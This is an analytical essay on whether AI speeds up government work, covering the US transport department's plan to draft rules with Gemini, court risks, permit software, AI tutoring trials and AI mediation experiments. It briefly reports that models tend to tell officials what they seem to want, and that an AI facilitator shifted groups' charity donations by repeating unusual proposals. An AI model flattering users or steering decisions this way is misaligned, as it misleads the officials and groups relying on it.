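In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini model could write regulations. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, revealed the plan the following month, using department records and interviews with six employees. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule. At a later meeting the department's chief lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, said a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for the draft itself.

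Zerzan judged success mostly by volume. According to notes of the meeting, he said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, adding that the department was "flooding the zone".

The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got a document that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part that people have to obey. Another employee said the department had also used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration but had not published it. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was as far ahead as it claimed, and one called the claim marketing.

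Even if an agency drafted a major rule in 30 days, the whole process would take about nine months, because the usual White House reviews, public comment period and delay before the rule takes effect add up to about 240 days. That assumes officials read and answer the comments instantly. Nine months is still much faster than the four-year average that GAO found, but the plan would achieve it only if writing accounts for most of the time outside those 240 days. If writing takes a third of the process and Gemini instantly does 90% of it, the process becomes 30% shorter, so a four-year rule would still take almost three years.

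The presenter wasn't worried about Gemini's factual errors, because employees would catch them. One employee took this to mean that their job would be to proofread Gemini's drafts. Since Donald Trump's return to office, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules and warned that people would get hurt.

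Other agencies have been less ambitious. The Treasury reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the repeal documents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether a public comment supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The transport department also uses AI to sort comments by topic and attitude.

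### How much text can officials check?

Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy organisation Governing for Impact, thinks that agencies should supervise language models as they would junior employees. His *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) lists many useful tasks for the models, such as reviewing the literature, testing a proposal for weaknesses and sharpening prose. But he wants agencies to use no more AI text than people have time to check.

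To see roughly how tight that limit could be, suppose a careful reviewer checks ten pages an hour, including the citations, and a draft is 300 pages long. Each draft takes 30 hours to check, so an office with ten reviewers who each spend 15 hours a week on this work can check five drafts a week. Gemini, at 20 minutes a draft, could write 120 in a 40-hour week. The other 115 would have to wait or go out unchecked, so a faster model would not help this office.

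Ascher also advises agencies not to use a model when checking its answer takes as much work as doing the task without the model. For example, a lawyer can easily check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with a particular court decision, but checking that the rule is consistent with every relevant decision means redoing the research.

Ascher is unsure whether comment sorting passes this test. US agencies have to respond to every significant comment, and a single rule may receive thousands of comments. An official has to read them to know whether a summary left something out. Ascher suggests trying the tool on old rules, for which the agency has already analysed the comments by hand, or checking its summary of new comments against a sample that officials consider important.

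A tool that sorts comments by counting supporters and opponents gives officials little help with their legal duty to answer arguments. If 10,000 people send the same letter and one engineer points out that a required valve fails in cold weather, the engineer's comment deserves the longer answer.

Models also tend to give users the answer they seem to want. An official who asks for reasons to repeal a rule will probably get some, even if they are weak. Ascher therefore wants agencies to tell models to set out the objections first, and wants reviewers to see the prompts along with the answers. He also recommends asking the same question several times, because an answer that changes between attempts is probably unreliable. These steps take time, and agencies that skip them lose much of the protection.

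### When a court sends the rule back

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US rulemaking, courts can set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Ascher (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that judges are supposed to defer to the agency, but in practice they often search its reasoning for factual and logical errors. An invented citation is easy for an opponent's lawyers to find, and a made-up article number like those in the Romanian memoranda could help to get a whole US rule set aside.

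Philip Wallach, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gave a similar warning in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He was shocked at how casually officials talked about using AI. He said that a judge can strike down a rule if the agency did not follow the required procedures, and that mistakes become hard to spot once AI drafting is routine. He objects to using AI as an excuse for cutting corners, not to AI itself.

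In the earlier hypothetical example, a rule took 36 months to make by hand and 27 months with AI tools, a saving of nine months. If a court takes 18 months to strike the rule down and the agency then spends 36 months making a new one by hand, the failure adds 54 months. The tools therefore save time on average only if they raise the risk of failure by less than 9/54, or about 17 percentage points. The threshold would be higher if the rule stayed in force during the lawsuit, since the public would get some benefit from it, or if the agency could reuse part of its work.

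Nobody has published figures on how much AI drafting changes the risk that courts will overturn a rule. In July 2026, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. In August, according to SEJ, former federal officials were still warning that courts might overturn AI-assisted rules, which suggests they were describing a possible outcome rather than a series of past defeats.

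Agencies must also show reasoned decision-making, and Bloomberg reported that Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, said it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. This is a serious problem if an agency lets a model decide what a rule should require, but less so if officials decide, write down their own reasons and use the model to look for mistakes, because the court then examines the officials' reasons.

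Schneier's essay in Schneier on Security responds to critics of the UAE plan, who feared that AI would make up facts or misunderstand justice. It points out that people make mistakes in laws too. A typo in a 900-page law nearly brought down the US health care reforms before the Supreme Court excused it in 2015. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on water meter replacement that a councillor had written with ChatGPT. The essay supports such use of AI but says the councillor should have told his colleagues before the vote.

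These positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of law. A council can generally pass an ordinance on water meters without proving in court that it considered every objection, but a US agency may have to defend its reasoning in detail, so the same tool can be fairly safe for a councillor and risky for an agency. A short ordinance on a practical problem is also much easier to check than a safety rule for gas pipelines.

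The essay's greater concern is who controls the tools. AI could write separate provisions for thousands of special cases, which would let lobbyists and rulers hide favours where few readers would notice them. Political scientist Amy McKay calls such loopholes "microlegislation". More complicated laws would also take longer to review, so a government that used AI this way could lose time after drafting.

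### Searching old laws

Governments have also used AI to find old provisions they might repeal. In 2025 San Francisco and a Stanford University laboratory built a tool that searched the city's nearly 16 million words of law for reports that officials must write. The tool found 528 such reports, and the city marked 140 for elimination, according to the Cato Institute's *Breaking Bureaucracy with Artificial Intelligence*.

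By an estimate in the same article, reading the whole federal code of over 100 million words would take three and a half years. At that rate, one person would need more than six months to read San Francisco's laws. The task also passes Ascher's test, because an official can check each result by reading a single provision. But the figures count reports found, and the article does not compare the time with and without the tool. Marking a report for elimination also does not repeal the legal requirement to produce it, and according to the article, reform still needs human approval and political will.

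Ohio began using AI to revise its regulations in 2020. Jon Husted, then the state's lieutenant governor, claims that this removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary rules, according to Schneier on Security. The figure warrants some caution because it comes from a politician describing his own project. Word count is also a poor measure of how much work a rule causes, because one sentence can require a company to rebuild a factory.

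The federal plans went much further. A leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, with AI drafting the documents and lawyers editing them. Ascher thinks any proposal to automate most of a rulemaking task deserves extreme skepticism. Repealing a US rule usually requires the same kind of proposal, comment period and justification as making one, so a list of rules to repeal is only the start of the process.

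### Tools in parliaments

Parliaments have mostly bought or built tools for narrower jobs. Stokel-Walker describes several, none of which has a published figure for how much time it saves on a law.

Italy's Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, find overlaps and flag those that may be part of an attempt to delay a bill by flooding the chamber with amendments. The Senate says this lets staff compare the substance of amendments far faster than by hand. The Chamber of Deputies supports a separate project, GENAI4LEX-B, which summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards.

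Using AI to sort amendments could shorten the time a bill takes, because a chamber has to deal with the amendments before it votes. This would help only when a committee is waiting for the sorting rather than for a free date. Members who want to delay a bill can also use AI to write more amendments, which would offset some of the time saved.

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is adding an internal chatbot to Ulysses, its AI system for analysing and classifying legislative documents. It is also giving staff easier access to outside models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, with promises of strong security. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, warns that relying on such services exposes a parliament to breakdowns, sudden model changes and pressure from suppliers. The French government has reduced these risks by training its own model for legislative work.

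In 2025, New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's legislation, tested an AI tool that wrote first drafts of explanatory notes, which say what each clause of a bill does. The office was concerned about relying on the tool too much and about who would control the data. Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, who gives a good reason for the first concern: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." A drafter who has to explain a clause in plain words sometimes discovers that it doesn't do what the minister wanted.

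In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI program to look for mistakes in legislation. It found an error that had let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. Prime Minister Kristen Michal then encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills.

In this case people made the mistake and the AI did the checking. This works well because a lawyer can confirm a suspected error by reading the clause and the tax rules around it. Suppose a checker flags 50 clauses in a bill, 49 of them wrongly, and a lawyer needs 20 minutes for each. The review would take about 17 hours and cost far less than an error that loses €2 million a month until parliament corrects it. False alarms would matter more if every bill had hundreds of them, because tired reviewers might start to dismiss the flags.

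This kind of checker doesn't speed up the original law and may delay it by a day or two. It saves time later because the government doesn't have to find room in the parliamentary calendar for a correction. Since the biggest delays in lawmaking come from bargaining and crowded schedules, not having to go through parliament again could save more time than a faster first draft.

### Permits

Permits are easier to time than laws because an office receives many similar applications and records when each one arrives and when it is decided. A government could therefore show clearly whether AI made decisions faster.

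In Honolulu, the time taken to complete residential building permits fell by 70%, according to a Cato Institute article. The article attributes the drop to an AI system that flags missing documents and mistakes in applications, similar to one that the US Department of Energy is testing for connections to the electricity grid. It gives no starting figure, dates or city data. It does not say whether the measurement includes the time applicants spend correcting their plans, or whether the city hired staff or changed its procedures at the same time.

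A cut of that size is possible even if officials work no faster. Suppose a permit office has a queue of 40 days. An applicant who forgets a drawing finds out after 40 days, sends it in and goes to the back of the queue. If this happens twice, the permit takes 120 days. If software catches both mistakes before the applicant submits the plans, the permit takes 40 days, two thirds less. The office also handles fewer repeat applications, so the queue should shrink.

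The permit software saves only a few hours of work but removes months of waiting, because the delay came from the queue. By contrast, the tool in the 30-day plan for transport rules saves a great deal of writing but may save little waiting. A city could test the permit software by publishing the median number of days from first application to permit, before and after adoption. It should also publish the number of applications in each period, because a building slump could shorten the queue without any AI.

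The UAE makes a similar claim for its industrial services. *UAE revolutionises industrial transactions with AI* (Rasheed, 2026) reported in November that AI had cut transactions from five days to five minutes and was saving 14,600 working hours a year, roughly the work of eight full-time employees. Most of the five days must have been waiting, since elapsed time fell more than a thousandfold but the saving in work was modest. Such a large speedup is much more believable for a routine transaction than it would be for a law, because an official only has to confirm that an application meets existing rules.

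AI can also add to government backlogs. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School, told Stokel-Walker that people in the UK can already use an AI tool to object to planning applications. If objections take very little effort to write, planning officers will have more of them to read for every application. Schmitz suggests limiting each citizen to one submission, which would reduce the number of objections but require the office to check who is writing.

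## Trials of AI in teaching and training

A regulator can't enforce a law on AI until its staff understand the technology, and schools can't teach pupils about AI until their teachers do. If AI tutors help people learn faster, institutions might adapt sooner. Across many randomised trials, students who studied with AI tutors did somewhat better on average on later tests without them. But the trials report test scores, which don't directly show how much sooner a learner could finish learning the same material.

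### Reading the scores

Researchers usually report gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. On a test with an SD of 15 points, a gain of 0.2 SD is 3 points. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

Kraft (2020) argues in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* that effects the statistician Jacob Cohen would have called small, such as 0.2 SD, are large compared with those of most programmes in real schools. The median effect across the 747 randomised trials Kraft collected was 0.10 SD.

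*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) combined 14 trials that compared students with and without AI tutoring, then tested everyone without AI. Students who had used AI scored 0.19 SD higher on average, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. Individual results ranged from a loss of 0.19 SD to a gain of 0.86 SD.

### Five trials

The World Bank's *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested after-school English sessions with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in Nigeria. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers in Sierra Leone used the company's chatbot during ordinary maths lessons. In *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), human tutors in the US saw AI suggestions while they taught. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024),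 Turkish pupils practised maths with GPT-4, either as a plain chatbot or in a version that gave hints instead of answers. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it.

| Trial | Learners | Use of AI | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Simone and colleagues | 759 pupils, typically aged 15 | Twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks | Ordinary lessons, no extra sessions | +0.24 SD in English |
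| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes | Half of maths lessons for eight weeks | Ordinary maths lessons | +0.26 SD in maths |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,013 pupils and 783 tutors | Suggestions to tutors for seven weeks | Tutors without the suggestions | +4 percentage points in topics mastered |
| Bastani and colleagues | 839 high-school pupils | Four practice sessions | Practice without AI | −0.19 SD with the plain chatbot, −0.01 SD with the hint version |
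| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | One study session | The same session without AI | +0.28 SD straight after, +0.21 SD a week later |

The Nigerian programme gave pupils up to 18 extra hours of English, so its gain combines the effects of the chatbot, the extra time and the teachers who supervised. De Simone and colleagues doubt that extra time with teachers explains much of the gain, because tutoring in large groups usually has little effect. They suggest another trial in which one group gets a teacher but no AI.

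The result also depends heavily on the largest school. The programme raised scores on the whole final test, which covered English, digital skills and AI, by 0.31 SD, but by 0.16 SD when that school was excluded. Only 759 of the 1,328 pupils in the trial sat the test: 64% of the AI group and 50% of the others. The gain stayed positive when De Simone and colleagues adjusted for the missing pupils.

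The trial in Sierra Leone is more useful for judging learning speed, because teachers used AI within the normal timetable instead of adding hours. An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. But the uncertainty range is 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true effect could be close to zero or very large.

Stronger pupils gained more in both African trials. In Sierra Leone, the effect shrank by about 0.2 SD for each SD a pupil started below average, so a pupil one SD behind gained only about 0.06 SD. If adult learners show the same pattern, AI tutors will give the least help to the people who most need retraining.

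Because pupils often switched between tutors with and without the tool, Wang and colleagues used short tests at the end of sessions instead of the year-end maths test they had planned. They roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would raise the year-end score by 0.024 SD, about an eighth of the average gain from the 14 trials.

### AI tutors and human tutors

In *StudentBench* (2026), people learned about as much from AI tutors as from expert human tutors. The 2,383 participants practised questions from the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools, with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. One AI tutor cost about half a cent for each percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor.

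*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a smaller trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi, with 165 pupils in five UK schools. Pupils helped by Google's teaching model solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with only human tutors. Google had an interest in a good result, and its staff described the trial as exploratory.

The lower cost could save time even if nobody learns faster. If 10,000 officials need a course on AI and the available trainers can teach 500 a month, the last group finishes after 20 months. With an AI tutor, all 10,000 could start in the first month. As with Honolulu's building permits, most of the time saved would come from removing a queue.

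But in *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of studies on maths, AI seemed to help most when used alongside regular teaching, either in group work or with a teacher or tutor leading. If learners need a person in the room, the supply of teachers still limits how many can start at once.

### Why "years of schooling" misleads

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes the Sierra Leone gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. The World Bank paper describes the Nigerian gains as 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. Taken literally, two years of material in six weeks would imply that AI could teach a three-year course in nine weeks, which is implausible.

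The Nigerian conversion uses equivalent years of schooling, a measure that compares a programme's effect with what pupils normally gain in a year. Evans and Yuan proposed it in *Equivalent Years of Schooling* because policymakers find standard deviations (SD) hard to understand. De Simone and colleagues count 0.24 SD as 1.5 years, so they assume that a normal Nigerian school year adds about 0.16 SD.

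Other researchers assume that pupils normally learn much more in a year. *Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics* (Baird and Pane, 2019) gives an example in which 0.13 SD equals 0.22 extra years, so a full year is worth about 0.59 SD. By that standard, the Nigerian pupils' same gain in English equals 0.4 years instead of 1.5. A programme therefore seems to add more years of learning where pupils normally learn less in a year.

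Converting score gains into years of schooling gives absurd results for longer programmes. De Simone and colleagues estimate that full attendance for a school year would raise scores by 2.23 SD, assuming each session keeps adding as much as it did in the trial. At 0.16 SD per year of schooling, that would equal about 14 years of school.

RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) warns against such conversions for similar reasons. But NWEA's *Learning during COVID-19* cites a study in which teachers rated months of progress among the most informative ways to report results. Percentiles are almost as easy to understand and don't depend on what counts as a normal year. In Sierra Leone, the gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

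### Scores with the tool and without it

Pupils can produce much better work with AI and still learn less. In the Turkish trial, pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but then scored 17% worse on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The test gap was about five percentage points. Pupils with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems, but did no better on the test than pupils without AI.

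The undergraduates showed a similar gap. Contractor and Reyes read their chat logs and found that 9% of the AI users mostly had the chatbot do the work. Those students' essays scored 1.5 SD above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. Students who had mainly asked for explanations did better on the later test than students without AI. This comparison is weak evidence because 9% is only about seven people and they chose how to use the tool.

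Experiments that steer students towards particular uses of AI give stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, which used methods such as withholding answers, requiring notes or giving written guidance. In four, the steered students scored higher on later tests than students who used the same AI freely.

Among the undergraduates, more students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cut the overall immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, when the gain was 0.21 SD, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if AI made no difference.

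Students who had studied without AI also overestimated its effect. They guessed that it would have raised their later scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured gain was 3.9 points. A ministry that evaluates a course by asking trainees how much AI would help them could easily overestimate the benefit.

### From higher scores to less time

Because both groups of undergraduates studied for the same time, their scores allow a rough estimate of how much time AI could save. Students without AI improved from 31% correct before studying to 56% straight afterwards, and students with AI scored 7 points higher. If scores rise steadily during a session, a student with AI would reach 56% after about 27 minutes instead of 35. Scores on a test a week later suggest about 29 minutes. Students would then learn 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, well short of the doubling needed to keep pace if AI progress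 doubled. The saving would be larger if students learn least in the last few minutes.

Students who cut their study time may lose the benefit. Strömberg and colleagues (2026), whom Contractor and Reyes cite, found that among Chinese secondary pupils, AI lowered exam scores mainly for those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored the same.

Tutor CoPilot allows another estimate, since pupils had to pass a short test before moving to the next topic. If 60% pass at each attempt, a topic takes 1.67 attempts on average. Raising the pass rate by 4 points, the average effect in the trial, would cut that to 1.56 attempts, or 6% fewer. A 9-point rise, the largest among pupils of lower-rated tutors, would cut it to 1.45, or 13% fewer. These savings are useful but wouldn't transform a school year.

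### Adults at work

The tutors in that trial were adult employees, so the trial is also relevant to supporting workers. The tool suggested replies when a pupil made a mistake, and tutors could edit or ignore them. Tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year, while coaching a teacher costs at least $4,800.

But the tutors had the tool throughout the seven weeks, so the results don't show whether they had become better at teaching without it. They also used it sparingly, clicking a little over 2,000 times across 2,014 sessions.

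Contractor and Reyes summarise several studies that did compare workers' unaided skills, with mixed results:

- Adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI, according to Cruces and colleagues (2026).
- Senior patent lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not, according to Autor and colleagues (2026).
- Software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test without it, according to Shen and Tamkin (2026).

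The study of patent lawyers is the closest to government work, since officials who draft rules also need precise legal wording. Experienced lawyers may have learned from the assistant because they could judge its suggestions. If the same is true in a ministry, AI drafting tools would do little to help new recruits become skilled drafters, and the ministry will later need such people to check AI's work. Hamsa Bastani, who co-wrote the Turkish study, told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use AI as a crutch may never build the skills they need to use it well.

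The African trials offer some evidence on training public employees, because state-school teachers first had to learn how to run the lessons. Training took three days in Nigeria and five to six hours in Sierra Leone, so a school system could probably train its teachers to use such a tool quickly. In focus groups, Sierra Leonean teachers said that Gemini had expanded their knowledge and shown them new ways to explain familiar topics. The undergraduates' guesses are a reason to treat these impressions with caution.

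The most useful measure for a government that needs new AI inspectors would be time to competence, or how long a recruit takes to reach a set standard. Scores after a fixed course measure this only indirectly. A regulator could give an AI tutor to a random half of its recruits, test everyone every two weeks without AI help, and count the weeks until each person passes. The test should include spotting errors in AI-written documents, since inspectors will have to do that.

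### When the institution sets the pace

The Nigerian trial also shows that pupils can learn about AI before it enters the curriculum. In June and July 2024, pupils spent the first session of a six-week program learning how to use a chatbot and what could go wrong. On the final test, they scored 0.31 SD higher than the comparison group on knowledge of AI. In May 2025, ten months after the sessions ended, De Simone and colleagues recommended that schools introduce AI literacy early in the curriculum and that teachers get training for it. Schools would still have to add the subject to their timetables.

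A government that accepts such advice has to agree on what pupils should learn, write the course, train teachers and set an exam. Suppose a ministry starts on 1 January 2027, takes 14 months to consult and write the course, and then takes 12 months to train teachers and design the exam. The course is ready at the end of February 2029, and teaching starts that September, when the school year begins. If the course lasts two years, the first pupils take the exam in the summer of 2031.

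If AI tools save the ministry five months of preparation, the course is ready at the end of September 2028, just too late for the new school year, and the exam still happens in 2031. If they save six months, teaching starts a full year earlier. A small saving can therefore bring teaching forward by a year or not at all, depending on where it falls in the school calendar.

An AI tutor does not change any of these dates. Pupils who learn the material in half the time still wait for the exam unless the ministry shortens the course or lets them take it early. Professional qualifications that require a fixed period of supervised practice have the same limit. A faster learner could cover more in that period, but employers would not get qualified staff any sooner.

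Equipment problems can also delay a new course. The World Bank team chose Nigerian schools that already had computer labs, but power cuts and internet failures still disrupted sessions. De Simone and colleagues note that salaries and other running costs take up much of many education budgets, so buying computers may require changing priorities across government.

A quick policy change can still take years to improve learning, as in Sierra Leone. In 2018 its government began spending more than 20% of its budget to remove school fees, and enrolment surged. Qualified teachers remain scarce, and fewer than two-thirds of pupils finish junior secondary school. An AI tutor can't make a pupil stay in school, though it might help teachers cope with larger classes.

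Ministries also need evidence before they adopt a tool, and gathering it takes time. The Sierra Leone trial ran from 6 October to 5 December 2025, and Google published the results on 9 June 2026. Google had replaced the model with a newer version on 18 November, during the trial. The research team kept the trial short so that schools could get answers quickly, and left lasting effects to longer studies. Schools will probably be using a different model by the time such a study ends.

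## Experiments with AI in forecasting, mediation and group decisions

A parliament with well-trained members and excellent drafts can still spend years disagreeing. Whether AI tools could have sped up the EU AI Act much depended mostly on whether they could shorten the bargaining. In experiments with AI systems that help people agree, some groups did better with AI help, and the best AI forecasting systems now roughly match skilled people. But the group experiments set the length of the discussions in advance, so they can't show whether AI helps people agree sooner.

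### How an AI mediator writes a compromise

Mediators often meet each side privately and then propose a text that everyone might accept. Google DeepMind, an AI developer, built a system that does this in writing and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could debate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK, usually in groups of five.

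Each group took about 15 minutes to discuss a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Members spend five minutes writing down their opinions in private, in 65 words on average.
2. A language model writes many possible group statements based on these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the statements, and the software counts these predictions as votes.
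4. Members rank the statements that did best, and the software returns the group's favourite.
5. Members criticise the favourite in private, and the system uses their comments to write revised statements.
6. Members rank the revised statements and choose between the best one and the earlier favourite.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give 32 as an example of how many statements the first model might write. They name the Schulze method as one way to count the votes. It compares the statements in pairs. Suppose the second model predicts these rankings for a group of five:

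| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |
| One | B | A | C |

Statement B has the fewest first choices, but it wins because three of the five members prefer it to A and three prefer it to C. The rule favours a text that most people prefer to each alternative, even if few people like it best. Near-copies of a statement also don't split the vote, which is useful because a language model can easily write ten versions of the same idea.

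### What the groups agreed on

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for writing the statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, but the mediators were not professionals and didn't get a round of criticism. The AI wrote longer statements, but participants agreed with them more even after the researchers allowed for length.

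Some people also changed their minds. In the first of the three main sets of trials, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Tessler and colleagues also measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, which rose by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves that measure by 40 points, so the average gain is roughly equivalent to one person switching sides in every five discussions. In another 75 groups, where members only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement did not change.

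The gain may come more from the procedure than from the AI. An exploratory analysis found that a group's views converged by a similar amount whether a human mediator's statement or the AI's won.

Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum rules rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike a real citizens' assembly, the virtual one did not include fact-finding or expert testimony.

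A statement that everyone can accept may avoid the hard part of a question. Politicians from every party could endorse "AI companies should act responsibly" and still disagree about fines. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe objects that Habermas himself never argued that discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. Such an account could help legislators prepare, but they would still have to negotiate.

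### How much time a mediator saves

The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. But participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops (*Habermolt*, 2026). In the virtual assembly, the system produced four initial statements and four revised ones for each question, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026). At about 126 words each, the eight statements total about 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. Reading them and writing the first opinion therefore took about nine of the 15 minutes, not counting the time spent writing criticisms.

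If a human mediator needed five minutes for each of two statements, the AI would cut a 25-minute discussion to 15 minutes. But the assembly met for an hour a week for three weeks, so it would have ended on the same day with either mediator.

Tessler and colleagues open their 2026 paper with the reform of how the US allocates kidneys for transplant. Patients, doctors and other experts agreed on a widely praised system after many rounds of consultation, but it took 20 years. An AI mediator could have shortened this a lot only if people spent much of that time waiting for somebody to word a compromise. The paper doesn't break down how the 20 years were spent.

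None of the experiments described here measured how long groups took to agree. Tessler and colleagues gave every group the same schedule. Of two later experiments on live discussions, one set a five-minute maximum and the other a five-minute minimum. Reviews of the field also leave out time to agreement. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), for example, lists measures of a discussion's quality but not its length. A better trial would let groups talk until every member accepts the same text, with and without an AI mediator, and record how long they take.

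### When members hold different facts

Some groups decide badly because each member knows something that the others don't. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, studied this problem in 138 groups of three strangers, who had to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Everyone saw four facts about each candidate, and each member privately held two more. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool them to identify the best one. Members earned a bonus if they all chose that person.

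In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 monitored the chat. After each new message, it scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: a summary, a prompt to a quiet member, or an argument for another candidate. The system sent the best response if it scored above 70. The AI never saw the facts about the candidates, so it could help only by improving the discussion. Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly. With AI, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did so when the messages went to the whole group, and the result was the same when they went privately to each member.

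Groups with the shared facilitator also revealed more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. The trial had only 46 groups of each kind, so the true gain in correct decisions could be much smaller or larger than it found.

An earlier trial of the same kind, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), recruited 1,475 people and had GPT-4o, an older model, send a message every 90 seconds. According to Córdova and colleagues, groups shared more information but did not reliably make better choices. They think their own system did better because it targeted particular problems and chose when to send messages, though the newer model may also have helped.

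### When members want different things

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three decided how to divide money between charities, a task without a correct answer. Their choices determined how the researchers donated $7,200. In the main study, each of 225 groups held three five-minute discussions: one without AI, one with an AI that summarised, and one with an AI that asked questions when the discussion seemed to be going wrong.

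Neither kind of AI significantly increased agreement, although participants preferred having an AI. Agreement had little room to rise, because the median score after the first discussion was already 91 out of 100.

The AI did change where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning AI than without AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. In the transcripts, the AI appeared to give extra weight to unusual proposals by repeating them. Participants said the AI made the discussion more inclusive, but members' shares of the conversation were no more equal. A parliament that judged an AI mediator only by how much members liked it could miss this kind of influence on a budget.

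The AI also took up discussion time. In a smaller study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 540 words in each five-minute chat, while the three people together wrote 116. Reading the AI's messages would take more than two of the five minutes.

### Information and interest

Sharing the facts resolves disagreements that come from different information, but not conflicts of interest, in which the parties gain from different outcomes. The job and charity experiments suggest that AI helps more with differences of information, but the evidence is weak, since the studies used different AI systems and the charity groups already agreed on most things. Opinions on prisons and asylum, which depend partly on values, also changed in the virtual assembly, but none of the participants stood to lose a job or a market if the other side won.

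The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk AI duties involved both kinds of disagreement. One question was when the technical standards would be ready. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline by more than a year. With a trustworthy forecast of that delay in 2023, negotiators could have set a later date or tied the start of the duties to the standards. The EU might then have avoided passing a second law to change the date.

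The other question was who should bear the burden of a delay. A company that sells software for screening job applicants saves money if its duties start 16 months later. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects goes without the Act's protection for those 16 months. Both could know when the standards will be ready and still want different dates. An AI mediator could clarify this trade-off and might suggest a compromise, such as earlier duties for the largest suppliers, but at least one side would still lose something.

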